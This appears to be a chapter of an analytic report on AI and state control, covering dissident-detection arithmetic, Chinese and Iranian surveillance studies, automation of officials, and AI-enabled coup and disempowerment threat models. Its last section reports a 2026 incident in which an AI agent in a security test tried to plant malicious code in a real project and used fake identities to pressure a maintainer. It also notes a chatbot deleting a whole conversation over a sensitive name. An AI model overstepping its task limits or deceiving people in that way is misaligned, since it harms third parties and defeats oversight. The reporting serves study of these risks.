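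## Judging whether AI can pick out dissenters from a whole population

Unlike blocking a website, stopping opponents before they organize requires a government to identify people who have good reason to hide their opposition. In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that AI could solve this problem by letting dictators collect and analyse far more information. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, disagreed, partly because officials in dictatorships falsify politically important data.

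Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, make the most detailed case against Harari's view. A system that scores citizens for risk needs a threshold above which it flags someone. A low threshold produces many false positives, so the police harass innocent people and cause resentment. A high one produces false negatives, so real opponents go unnoticed. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "calibration dilemma" and give three reasons why better AI won't remove it:

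- Active dissidents are rare, so false alarms greatly outnumber correct ones.
- People adapt. They use coded language or leave their phones at home, and a model trained on last month's behaviour becomes a poor guide to this month's.
- Officials distort the data. They hide incidents when their superiors want stability and exaggerate threats when their superiors want vigilance. Companies that sell the software overstate its reliability.

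The third reason is familiar from the Soviet factories and the Chinese air pollution readings. The first reason makes the limit look mathematical.

### Rare dissenters and false alarms

Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. "Accuracy" can mislead here, because a system that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.999% of these people. Suppose instead that the system flags 99% of the threats and clears 99% of everyone else:

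real threats flagged: 0.99 × 10 ≈ 10

innocent people flagged: 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000

Only about 0.1% of the people flagged are real threats. In a country of 1.4 billion, the same system would flag about 14 million innocent people.

Raising the threshold would be of limited help. If a stricter setting flagged 0.1% of innocent people but only seven of the ten threats, the police would have a list of about 1,000 people, and more than 99% of them would still be innocent.

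But the police don't have to arrest everyone on the first list. It has cut a million people to about 10,000 while keeping nearly all the threats, so someone on it is about 100 times as likely to be a threat as the average citizen. A second check could then examine only those 10,000, and a third could examine whoever remained. If each check is 99% accurate and independent of the others, the results improve quickly:

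| Checks failed | Innocent people still flagged | Threats still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10,000 | 9.9 | 0.1% |
| Two | 100 | 9.8 | 9% |
| Three | 1 | 9.7 | 91% |

Independence means that an innocent person who fails one check is no more likely than any other innocent person to fail the next, which is doubtful. A lawyer who defends dissidents phones them, meets them and writes about their cases, so call analysis, location tracking and message scanning could all flag the lawyer for the same innocent reason. If half the innocent people who failed the first check also failed the second, 5,000 would remain instead of 100, and only 0.2% of the flags would be right. The checks can also miss people for a shared reason, since an organizer who leaves their phone at home may get past all three.

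Human reviewers aren't necessarily independent either. They can see that the computer has flagged someone, and they may get into trouble if they clear a person who later leads a protest. An officer who investigates from scratch would provide a better check, but at one working day per person, 10,000 flags would occupy about 45 officers for a year. Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that human review creates a bottleneck, though a government that feared an uprising might be willing to assign 45 officers per million people.

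The result also depends on who counts as a threat. Ten in a million might describe people capable of organizing a national movement. Truex, interviewed with two other China scholars in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, uses the example of one dissident in every hundred people. At that rate, a single 99% accurate check of a million people would flag 9,900 dissidents and 9,900 others, so half the flags would be correct.

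### Is the limit mathematical?

Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach". The share of flags that are right is

*ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the base rate, *s* is the share of threats the system flags and *f* is the share of innocent people it flags. With ten threats per million, about half the flags would be right if *f* fell to one in 100,000. That is a thousand times better than the 1% in the example, but nothing in the formula rules it out. A better model can reduce both kinds of error at once. There would still be a trade-off at the threshold, but it could become small enough for a government to live with.

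The arithmetic shows how good a system must be, but judging whether anyone can build it takes other evidence. The stronger reasons for doubt are that people adapt, officials distort the data, and some dissent hasn't begun yet. Someone who will join a protest next month because a bank freezes their savings may have no complaint today, so no amount of data about the present will reliably identify them. These practical limits are good reasons to expect many errors, but how much they matter could change as AI improves.

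Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works much better when the state already has a suspect. A camera that searches a million faces for ten wanted people will also produce false matches, but an officer can resolve most of them by checking an identity card, whereas no document shows whether someone is going to protest.

Many of the successes of digital surveillance are of this easier kind, in which people have already done something that drew attention to them and the state only has to find out who they are. The Moscow metro's surveillance system identified Nikolay Glukhin, an activist who had staged a one-person demonstration in 2019. (In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his privacy.) During the 2022 protests in Iran, the authorities could identify protesters within hours after they opened social media accounts, according to DW's *What you can do to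 bypass authoritarian surveillance* (2026). In China that year, registered SIM cards, device numbers and real-name rules helped the police find critics of the government's covid policy.

### When errors don't matter much to the regime

A government can use an inaccurate system if it doesn't mind the errors. Jennifer Pan, a political scientist at Stanford, told Truex that Chinese officials will accept many false positives to avoid any false negatives. In the example of a million people, acting on every flag makes sense to an official if

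9.9 × cost of missing a threat > 10,000 × cost of bothering an innocent person

which means that missing a threat must be about 1,000 times as bad. That isn't an extreme ratio for someone whose career could end with a large protest, especially if a flag leads only to a phone call or a visit. The innocent person bears most of the cost of a mistake, and the official may bear none of it.

Anastasopoulos and Lian expect the resentment to build until it threatens the regime. They point to China's strict covid controls, which led to nationwide protests in November 2022, when demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper. The government dropped most of the controls within weeks. Anastasopoulos and Lian call such swings between tightening and loosening "threshold whiplash". But Pan argues that the backlash occurred because the lockdowns disrupted daily life for a large part of the population. If a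 system harasses 1% of people and the rest associate it with less street crime, there may be no backlash. Margaret Roberts, who studies censorship, added in the same interview that a more accurate system might cause less resentment and so be harder to oppose.

Surveillance can deter people whom it would never have caught. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates can't tell whether the guard is watching them. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which people decide how much dissent to express based on how much they want to dissent, how bold they are and how likely they think punishment is. In such a model, people respond to the risk they perceive, which a government can raise by exaggerating what its software can do.

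Deterrence also doesn't depend on the base rate. In the 99% example, dissenting raises a person's chance of being flagged from 1% to 99%. That is a strong reason to keep quiet, even though 999 out of 1,000 flags are wrong and the police learn little from any one of them. A system that is very poor at picking out dissenters can therefore still be very good at discouraging dissent, as long as being flagged has unpleasant consequences.

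Fear does depend on the system being somewhat accurate, or at least on people believing it is. If the system flagged 30% of quiet people and 35% of dissenters, staying quiet would offer almost no protection. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that the bluff can fail once people see such errors. Nandong, in *State surveillance and collective dissent*, finds in a theoretical model that surveillance can reduce dissent by creating a climate of fear, because citizens expect a better-informed government to repress more, but can also increase dissent by helping citizens coordinate. Determining which effect is larger in a particular country requires data.

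### Surveillance and arrests in China

The best data come from China, where the government introduced surveillance systems in some places before others. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) studies the Golden Shield Project, a national police programme. The programme's first phase linked population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations, and to tools for monitoring the internet. A second phase added street cameras.

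Xu compared changes in spending and arrests between counties with and without the systems. After the first phase, counties with a completed system spent between 4% and 12% more on police, prosecutors and courts than they otherwise would have, depending on the statistical method. They also spent less than expected on welfare and agriculture. Xu's explanation is that a government has to keep everyone fairly content when it can't identify its opponents, but finds it cheaper to arrest them once it can.

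For the second phase, Xu used a database of people detained for political reasons between 2006 and 2017. The 660 counties and districts that piloted the cameras each arrested about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than the others. The average was 0.13, so Xu describes the increase as almost a doubling. The cameras probably contributed to the rise, because past political arrests did not predict which counties became pilots, and arrests in the two groups had followed similar trends before the cameras arrived. The counts are incomplete because they include only cases that human rights groups heard about.

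The relative increase is large, but it amounts to one extra recorded arrest a year for every ten counties, which have about five million people between them. A 99% accurate scan of those people would have flagged some 50,000 innocent ones. Xu's figures don't include people the police warned or followed without arresting, but the figures look more like the results of a watchlist than of a search through the whole population. The Golden Shield included a separate database of people for priority monitoring. A local official told Xu that when a petitioner on a blacklist booked a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, the system alerted the police, who sent officers to stop the trip.

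By 2017 the difference in arrests between the two groups of counties had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide. Other counties may also have installed their own cameras by then. These explanations imply different things about how far the system reaches, and the data can't distinguish between them.

### Face recognition and later unrest

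An increase in arrests doesn't show that protest fell. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) looked at unrest itself. They used a database that extracts events from news articles to collect 9,267 reports of local unrest in China from 2014 to 2020, and matched these reports with nearly three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. They identified the contracts in which police and other security agencies bought services from face-recognition companies.

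Police bought more face recognition in the three months after an outbreak of unrest. This makes a simple comparison misleading, because places with more AI often had more unrest to begin with. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which makes unrest more or less likely on a given day and which police purchases can't affect. If the technology works, weather that favours unrest should produce less of it in prefectures (the level of government below provinces) that have already bought more face recognition.

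They found that a one-standard-deviation increase in a prefecture's past purchases, a fairly large difference between prefectures, reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter. The reduction was about half when police had bought both face recognition and high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone had no clear effect, which suggests that identifying people matters more than filming them. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect either, so the result doesn't simply reflect local governments that like new technology.

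This is the strongest evidence against the view that AI surveillance is mostly bluff, though the size of the effect is uncertain. With all controls included, the reduction is 28%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 54%. The study was not a randomized experiment, so police forces that bought more of the technology may also have been stricter in other ways, although controlling for police hiring hardly changed the result. Those forces may also have been better at keeping unrest out of the news. Only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as threats of a boycott, but the pattern was similar for all three.

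Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that China owes its political stability mainly to AI. Their result also doesn't show that the software found unknown dissenters. Police could have got the same effect by identifying people who attended one protest and visiting them before the next, or by making everyone else afraid to attend. So Anastasopoulos and Lian could be right that prediction across a whole population works badly, even if AI prevents a good deal of protest.

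### Teaching software what to censor

Censorship requires less accuracy than arrests do, because a mistake usually removes a harmless post rather than taking away someone's freedom. If the government wants to remove 1,000 of the million posts a platform receives, a 99% accurate filter deletes 990 of those 1,000 and about 10,000 innocent posts. Most of the deletions are wrong, but the people affected may just complain and post again.

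Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the censorship of a joke on the messaging service WeChat in September 2025, when a microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. A user sent a colleague a joke about immortality. It remained on the sender's computer but vanished from their phone, and the colleague never received it. This needn't have involved sophisticated AI. According to ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship*, platforms generally use lists of forbidden keywords and either delete a post that contains one or send it to a person for review.

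A keyword list can't distinguish a joke about Xi from a vitamin advertisement that contains the same words, and it misses criticism that avoids the listed words. Language models can use the whole message. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned that language models could learn to identify political dissent from only a few examples. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes a leaked dataset of 133,000 pieces of content, with instructions for AI models to sort them into 38 categories and rank their sensitivity. Nobody has established who made the dataset, so it is better evidence that somebody was building such a system than of how well it worked.

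Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, argues that censorship weakens the software that carries it out. People who fear punishment avoid sensitive subjects or use puns and code words, which leaves few examples of open dissent for a model to learn from. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. In an earlier study, *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), Yang and Roberts showed that censorship affects what software learns. They trained language software on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese online encyclopedia, and on the uncensored Chinese Wikipedia. The two versions associated very different adjectives with subjects such as democracy and collective action.

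Yang then tested the effect on censorship, using 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and a real company's model for scoring political sensitivity. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), accuracy was lower where there had been more censorship and repression, and it fell further during crises, when people began to say what they really thought. An AI censor would therefore be least accurate when the government most needed it. Adding more Weibo posts barely helped, since people had censored themselves in those too.

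Farrell reports that posts from Twitter improved accuracy significantly, because Chinese speakers there said things that people on Weibo avoided. Law writes that foreign data can't make up for the shortage, partly because people in China use different slang. Both could be right if the foreign posts closed only part of the gap. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023), Yang and Roberts also warn that data from democracies is valuable to repressive governments.

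Language models probably reduce the data problem further. Their training text comes from around the world and includes a great deal of open criticism of governments, including China's, so they need few local examples. A censor can explain a new code word to a model in a sentence instead of collecting thousands of posts. Law's claim that "AI cannot censor ideas it has never read" is therefore too strong for current models, which can often recognize a familiar complaint in new words. But somebody still has to notice a symbol whose meaning isn't in the text, such as a blank sheet of paper.

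A model that won't discuss sensitive subjects would make a poor censor. Pan was asking the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek about visiting the Great Wall when Mao Zedong came up, and the whole conversation disappeared, including the ticket information. Roberts found that DeepSeek refused to answer some questions about Chinese legal documents. But a police agency could presumably use a version without those restrictions.

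Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy* (a different paper from the one on face recognition), examined an automated censor sold by a leading Chinese internet company. They found that its decisions differed notably from those of human censors, and concluded that its main strength was sorting information and profiling users on a large scale. This should worry dissidents more than a few extra deletions, because the police can use a profile to decide whom to watch even if the software leaves that person's posts alone.

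People still do much of the work. Open Technology Fund's *A Silent, Silencing Industry* (2025) describes a growing Chinese market for human censors, whose jobs are low-paid and labour-intensive. Law reports that software makes the first selection and people decide the ambiguous cases. In surveillance systems that China exports, analysts also adjust the software's sensitivity, so they face the calibration dilemma directly.

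The shortage of honest speech is a bigger obstacle to finding dissenters than to deleting posts. To delete posts, a censor only needs to recognize criticism that someone has written, and a better model can do that. But the model can't infer the opinions of someone who writes nothing, and more people will stay silent as fear of the software grows.

### Iran's street cameras

Enforcing Iran's dress code avoids this difficulty because violations are visible. The law requires women to cover their hair and bodies. After the protests that began in 2022, the government installed street cameras that use AI to detect women who don't comply. The software doesn't have to infer what a woman thinks or plans, and women who go out uncovered are not especially rare.

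Even so, Anastasopoulos and Lian write that before the uprising of January 2026, the cameras were failing to stop women from defying the rule. The cameras also didn't prevent the uprising, in which millions of people protested in all 31 provinces. The government survived by shooting protesters, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

One possible reason is that identifying people is faster than punishing them. Suppose 1,000 women in a city go out uncovered each day, the cameras identify all of them and officials can punish 500. Each woman then has a 50% chance of a penalty that day. If 100,000 go out uncovered, the chance falls to 0.5%, even if the cameras still identify everyone. Each woman who joins in therefore makes it slightly safer for the others. Automatic fines could remove the limit on punishments, but only if officials could collect them. The search for secret dissidents has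 a different problem, because the small number of targets makes the flags unreliable.

The Iranian evidence doesn't rule out that the cameras had an effect. Some women may have covered their hair because of them, and defiance might have spread faster without them. A better test would count uncovered women on streets with and without cameras, before and after the cameras arrived, and include neighbouring streets in case women were taking another route.

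## Judging what changes when software replaces officials

If Iran's street cameras could issue fines automatically, they would bypass the officials who might decide not to fine a woman. Many workarounds depend on people who can make exceptions. In Udaipur, nurses kept their pay because supervisors excused their absences, and in Jharkhand a ration dealer gave rice to a widow whose fingerprints kept failing. If software did the supervisors' and the dealer's jobs, both workarounds might disappear. Evidence from systems run by people would then lead us to underestimate an automated system.

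The argument has three steps:

1. A central authority has always needed intermediaries to apply its rules.
2. Many workarounds succeed because an intermediary ignores or excuses a violation.
3. Software can apply the rule without the intermediary, so those workarounds stop working.

This assumes that the software takes over the exact step where somebody used to ignore violations, and that nobody with a similar interest gains control of another step.

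The possible gain is large. In the earlier example of an invented control that acted on 28% of its target, officials ignored half of the truthful records. If software acted on all of them, that figure would double:

0.80 × 0.70 × 1.00 = 0.56

The other 44% would still escape, because they never entered the system or entered it under false details.

### Why officials choose whom to punish

*Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1969) is the classic account of why officials have so much discretion. Street-level bureaucrats are public employees, such as police officers, teachers and lower-court judges, who constantly deal with citizens, work fairly independently and can greatly affect people's lives. They often have too little time and information, face threats to their safety or authority, and must meet contradictory expectations. An officer who breaks up a bar fight may arrest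 both people because there is no time to find out who started it. Police can't enforce every law all the time, so they choose which laws to enforce and against whom, and they tend to go easier on offenders who seem sorry.

If Lipsky is right, software should remove some of this discretion but not all. A speed camera can record the hundredth car as easily as the first, so a shortage of officers no longer determines who gets a ticket. But people may still want the law to be enforced both strictly and with allowance for circumstances. Somebody has to choose between those aims when writing the software, instead of leaving the choice to an officer at the roadside.

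### Dutch speeding fines and student grants

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced how software replaced officials in the Netherlands. Until 1990, a Dutch driver caught speeding had several chances to persuade an official to be lenient. The police officer could give a warning instead of a ticket. If the driver didn't pay the ticket, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and after that a judge could consider the circumstances. If the driver ignored the judge's fine too, usually not much happened.

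Under the system introduced in 1990, a camera photographs the number plate, police staff enter the data, and a central agency's computer issues a fixed fine. Drivers can appeal to a prosecutor, but few do. Drivers could previously get a fine reduced by proving that a traffic sign was missing, but the new law also ended that.

Student grants changed more slowly. Officials once decided how much each student needed, and they gave women less because women could sew their own clothes. One department head saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. By the early 1980s, officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's decision. Automation therefore ended some prejudice as well as some favours.

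Bovens and Zouridis call the result a "system-level bureaucracy", in which computers decide routine cases and the staff mostly design and maintain the systems. They expect it in large, centralized agencies that handle many similar cases and apply laws that programmers can write as "if this, then that". A speed limit is easy to write this way, unlike a law against disturbing public order. They leave open whether policing, teaching and nursing would change in the same way.

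Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens report in their follow-up, *Automated Discretion* (2020), that computers decided 77% of Dutch child benefit applications in 2014 and about 90% of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. Officials were left with about 1.1 million returns, which the software had selected for them. Some hidden discretion also remained. Staff who enter data can shape the result, and one study the paper cites found that inspectors behaved strategically to protect their freedom to decide.

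The rest of the discretion moved to the programmers and analysts. They have to turn vague legal terms into exact ones, and a Dutch court rejected the interpretation of the travel expense rules built into the student grant software. A driver can't talk a programmer out of one speeding fine, because the programmer never sees the case. But an exemption written into the code would apply to every matching case, so influence over the few people who control the code becomes much more valuable.

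The two studies are good evidence that automation can prevent individual favours. They don't show how far the controls reach, because neither measured how many people sped or claimed money they weren't entitled to. A driver with false number plates, for example, can escape the fine without anybody's help.

### Soldiers who might refuse

The stakes are higher when software replaces soldiers and police, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organization Forethought. Anyone who wants to seize a country has needed many people to cooperate, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do those people's work, a small group or even one person might no longer need their cooperation.

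Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state or chief executive could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to them personally. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that appear to serve everyone. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at tasks such as cyberattacks, weapons development and planning. Their proposed remedies include rules that forbid AI systems from assisting a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing access to the most capable systems among several institutions.

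The argument assumes that AI can replace the particular people whose refusal would stop a coup, and that it will obey the plotters rather than the law. Nobody has staged such a coup, and plotters in past coups still needed soldiers, so those coups can't settle whether either assumption holds.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose influence over the state without a coup. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the security forces. Even a totalitarian state needs people to run its police, and those people can refuse an order or let the government fall. AI could take over these jobs one at a time, because each government wants to save money and keep up with its rivals. As a government came to depend less on its citizens, it could ignore them with fewer consequences. Better surveillance could also help it stop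 protests before they grew.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their people because they don't need their taxes. The comparison supports only part of the argument, because oil states still need human soldiers and clerks and so can't show what happens when a government needs almost nobody. The argument also assumes that governments respond to citizens mainly because they depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that this dependence is hard to judge because nobody has seen a society without it.

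This danger depends mostly on whether any essential step still needs somebody who might say no, so the share of work that AI does is a poor measure of it. Suppose a government needs 10,000 willing people to put down a protest, and automation cuts the number to 200. If 100 people refuse, the original force loses 1% of its members, but the smaller one loses half. But a ruler can choose and reward 200 people much more carefully than 10,000.

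### One screen for the whole country

China's leaders have a strong motive to bypass local officials, who play down riots and exaggerate successes. *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025) describes their goal of "one-screen governance", in which data from cameras and other sensors reach the top without officials rewriting them. China has about 700 million surveillance cameras, one for every two people. One shared data system covers the region around Beijing, with 109 million people, and another covers Shanghai and two neighbouring provinces, with 174 million. Together they cover about a fifth of the country's population.

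Weber writes that local officials will lose the ability to hide events, but doesn't claim that they have already lost it everywhere. Cities and provinces bought technology from different companies, and some of the systems can't exchange data. Information from Tibet still passes through layers of officials, and the national command centre is still a plan. Police robots can point out suspicious behaviour but can't arrest anyone. In the cities of Wuyishan and Yichang, the technology company Lenovo has introduced AI agents that can suggest decisions and carry them out, though people still set the goals and approve the most important decisions.

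Even where the data reach the centre, a camera shows only part of what an official might want to hide. It can show a crowd outside a bank, but not the false accounts that brought the crowd there. Officials can also interfere with what a sensor records, as they did with China's automated pollution monitors.

A central authority can also misjudge what it sees. In autumn 2024, tens of thousands of students in Henan province began cycling 65 kilometres at night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng, many to eat dumplings. The authorities watched the rides for weeks with cameras and drones, then abruptly stopped them in November when the bicycles clogged the highway. Weber blames human misjudgement, which better data would not necessarily have prevented.

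Bypassing local officials is also politically risky for national leaders. The security agencies have long tolerated complaints about local officials because these complaints deflect anger from the national leaders. If citizens know that Beijing can see everything, they may ask why it does nothing about their grievances. The leadership therefore has a reason to keep some intermediaries even if it no longer needs them for information.

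### The people behind the cameras

In *The Sentinel State*, the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that Chinese surveillance still depends mainly on the Communist Party's human resources rather than on facial recognition or GPS tracking, according to Cheung's (2024) summary. WBUR (2024) reports Pei's figure of 16 million citizens in a nationwide informant network, or about one person in 90.

The professional force is small by comparison. According to The Diplomat (2024), China has about 2 million uniformed police and probably 100,000 agents in its domestic security agency. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed 91,000 full-time officers, or 0.6% of the population. China would need 8.4 million officers to match that ratio.

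In China Leadership Monitor, Pei explains what the informants and local officials do that cameras can't. The authorities keep lists of "key individuals", including repeat petitioners, former soldiers and members of ethnic minorities, and somebody has to confirm who and where these people are. Technology helps, but it has many blind spots. An informant can leave a neighbour out of a report, so the system still allows the favours that automation is supposed to end. The figure of 16 million doesn't show how many informants report anything useful.

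Weber accepts much of Pei's account of the present but expects drones, self-driving cars and humanoid robots to take over the physical work. They therefore disagree mostly about how soon machines can replace a police officer at the door. Not all recent changes have reduced the number of intermediaries. *Pandemic State-Building* describes how China's urban subdistricts gained law-enforcement and administrative powers during the covid pandemic, which they will probably keep.

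### A censorship office with seven employees

Software can also give local officials more power to hide things. For *How Do Toothless Tigers Bite?*, Zhang, Xu and Liu spent three months in the summer of 2022 at a county-level internet office in eastern China and interviewed 42 current and former staff. Seven employees had to monitor more than 60 social media platforms for a district of over half a million people, and they had no authority to order a company to delete a post.

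The office got around these limits informally. It paid a private company for monitoring software and borrowed staff, who received no extra pay, from other government offices. Together they formed a group of about 100 people who posed as ordinary users and reported posts with the "Report" button on social media. If many people reported a post within a few minutes, the platform usually removed it. Platforms gave less weight to accounts that reported too often, so the staff were delighted when the researchers arrived with fresh accounts on their phones. In one week, the group targeted 301 posts and got 286 (95%) removed.

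These workarounds extended censorship beyond what the formal rules allowed. Many of the censored posts, such as videos of teenagers smoking at school and jokes about the new mayor's clothes, were no threat to the national government. If the platforms had used software that accurately checked whether each post broke a rule, the office might have censored less.

The monitoring software also helped the office find embarrassing posts before its superiors did, and it produced reports that staff could send upwards almost unchanged. Automation therefore strengthened the office as an intermediary. This was a single office, though Zhang and colleagues think it is fairly typical of those in mid-sized Chinese cities and counties. The case suggests that anyone assessing such software should find out who receives its alerts first and who can act on them before the centre knows.

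### Red codes for bank customers

During the pandemic, Chinese health code apps gave each person a colour, usually green, yellow or red. A red code could stop someone from travelling, entering public places or leaving home. Anastasopoulos and Lian recount that in 2022, after a corruption scandal led to a run on rural banks in Henan, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to protest.

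Without the app, officials would have needed people at stations and checkpoints to stop the depositors, and some of those people might have objected or sympathized. Because guards only had to see a red code and could believe it was a health measure, the app took away their chance to knowingly let depositors through. It also let a few officials misuse a national health system for a local purpose.

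The depositors could at least see that their codes had changed. A less visible penalty, such as a train ticket that always appears sold out, would be harder to prove. A log of who changed each code and why would help expose such misuse, but only if someone independent of the local government could read it.

### Xinjiang

Xinjiang is the hardest case for the claim that people always find a way around control. From 2017 the authorities in this western region of China detained Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps, around a million of them by many estimates. They closed so many ordinary ways of avoiding the state that the few people who still managed it barely reduced its overall reach.

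Police used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined data from checkpoints, phones, cameras and officials' reports and flagged people for investigation. Human Rights Watch examined the police app in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) and found that reasons for suspicion included using somebody else's phone, avoiding the front door and using an unusual amount of electricity, so people who tried to avoid surveillance could attract more of it.

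The *China Cables* (2019), leaked documents published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, show that the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official term for the camps, and criminally detained another 706, together 67% of those flagged. This figure doesn't measure how many had planned violence. Real threats were so rare that most of those detained were probably innocent even by the state's own standards, but the authorities were willing to detain them anyway.

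Control also relied heavily on mass policing. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold, who study Chinese policing, counted advertisements for more than 90,000 police and security jobs in Xinjiang in about a year. The government built thousands of small police stations and sent about a million state employees to visit families or stay in their homes. These people collected much of the information in the platform, and people also made the arrests. The app assigned officials tasks and rated their performance.

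Xinjiang has about 25 million people. Recruiting security staff at Xinjiang's rate across China would add about 5 million people, more than twice the country's uniformed police force. This gives a rough idea of how much human work AI would have to replace before a government could afford the same control everywhere.

Some officials in Xinjiang did not fully enforce the crackdown. *"Absolutely No Mercy"* (2019), Ramzy and Buckley's New York Times report on leaked government papers, describes Wang Yongzhi, a county party leader who ordered the release of more than 7,000 people from the camps. The party removed and prosecuted him. In 2017 it opened more than 12,000 investigations into party members in Xinjiang for failings in its campaign against separatism, over 20 times as many as in 2016.

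The state closed many workarounds that needed an official's help, but largely by frightening officials while employing more of them. This is strong evidence that officials' discretion does not always survive, but weaker evidence that software can replace officials, because no similar region had the same policing without the platform. The platform probably made the campaign faster and harder to avoid, but nobody can say by how much.

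### Which workarounds need an official

Automation most threatens workarounds that depend on an official's decision about a single case. It is less of a threat when people can keep their behaviour out of the system or give it false information themselves.

| Workaround | Whose help it needs | Likely effect of automation |
|---|---|---|
| A supervisor excuses an absence | The supervisor | Closes it, unless somebody can still enter exemptions |
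| A police officer gives a warning instead of a fine | The officer | Closes it where a camera records the offence |
| A local official hides a riot | Other officials, and often the media | Makes it harder if the centre receives the data directly |
| A driver uses false number plates | No official | Leaves it open until the system can detect false plates |
| Activists meet without their phones | No official | Leaves it open unless a missing signal is itself suspicious |
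| A critic pretends to be loyal | No official | Leaves it open, though the critic has to stay quiet |

Some workarounds fall between these groups. Borrowing a password requires a colleague's help but not an official's, and a fingerprint check at every login could prevent this. An activist without a phone can still be seen by a camera or reported by an informant, and in Xinjiang even an unusual routine could lead to a police visit.

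To find out whether automation is closing the workarounds that depend on an official, an investigator should first count everyone who can still change a result, including people who enter data, grant exemptions, handle appeals or edit the code. If supervisors excuse fewer absences but data clerks correct more records, the clerks may simply be doing the favours that supervisors used to do.

Connections should also matter less. If software has really replaced the officer's judgement, a mayor's cousin and a stranger who commit the same recorded offence should be equally likely to pay the fine. Bribes to the officials concerned should fall too, because they have less power over the outcome.

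The share of recorded offences that lead to a penalty isn't enough by itself. Suppose 1,000 drivers a week speed past a certain point. Officers record all of them but fine only 400. The town then installs an automatic system, which fines 95% of the drivers it can identify, but half the drivers start to hide their number plates:

before: 400 ÷ 1,000 = 40% fined

after: 0.95 × 500 = 475, or 47.5% fined

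The official penalty rate rises from 40% to 95%, while the chance that a speeding driver pays rises by less than eight percentage points. A separate count of speeding cars would reveal this difference and show whether fewer people were speeding.

For China, researchers could compile a list of protests and accidents from sources that local officials don't control, such as satellite images and interviews with people who have left the country. They could then check which events the central government learned of before local officials reported them. If one-screen governance works, the central government should learn of events first more often around Beijing than in Tibet, and more often after a province joins the shared system. Outsiders can rarely see what the central government knows, so they may have to rely on leaked records. Staffing is easier to observe. If local governments dismissed most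 of the people who check on key individuals, and petitioners still couldn't reach Beijing unnoticed, that would be strong evidence that machines had taken over the work Pei describes.

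## Judging whether AI agents keep to their limits

In 2014, Alter listed questions that a theory of workarounds might help answer. The paper was otherwise about people, but the last question was when software might be able to design and perform workarounds by itself. In 2026, two AI companies and a British government institute reported that AI agents had done something very like this, sometimes on real websites and against real people.

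Some limits on an agent are technical, such as a blocked connection. Others are instructions, which work only if the agent follows them. The 2026 cases include both.

### An attack during a security test

The most serious case happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it gave seven models a hacking exercise in which an agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. To test the models' full abilities, AISI left them connected to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

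UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions that went beyond the exercise, in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst of these runs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten runs to Mythos 5, which gives these rates:

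| Model | Runs | Runs that went beyond the exercise | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The 21% is weak evidence about ordinary use, where the filters are on and few people ask for a cyberattack. The nine runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

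In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise look impossible to solve within its scope. Obstacles like this lead nurses and office workers to improvise. But Mythos 5 also went beyond the exercise in runs where it had everything it needed for the permitted solution, so the obstacle can't fully explain its behavior.

Nobody had told the agents to leave strangers alone, because AISI had not thought it necessary. Alter's definition still fits, as it covers departures from what managers expect as well as from written rules.

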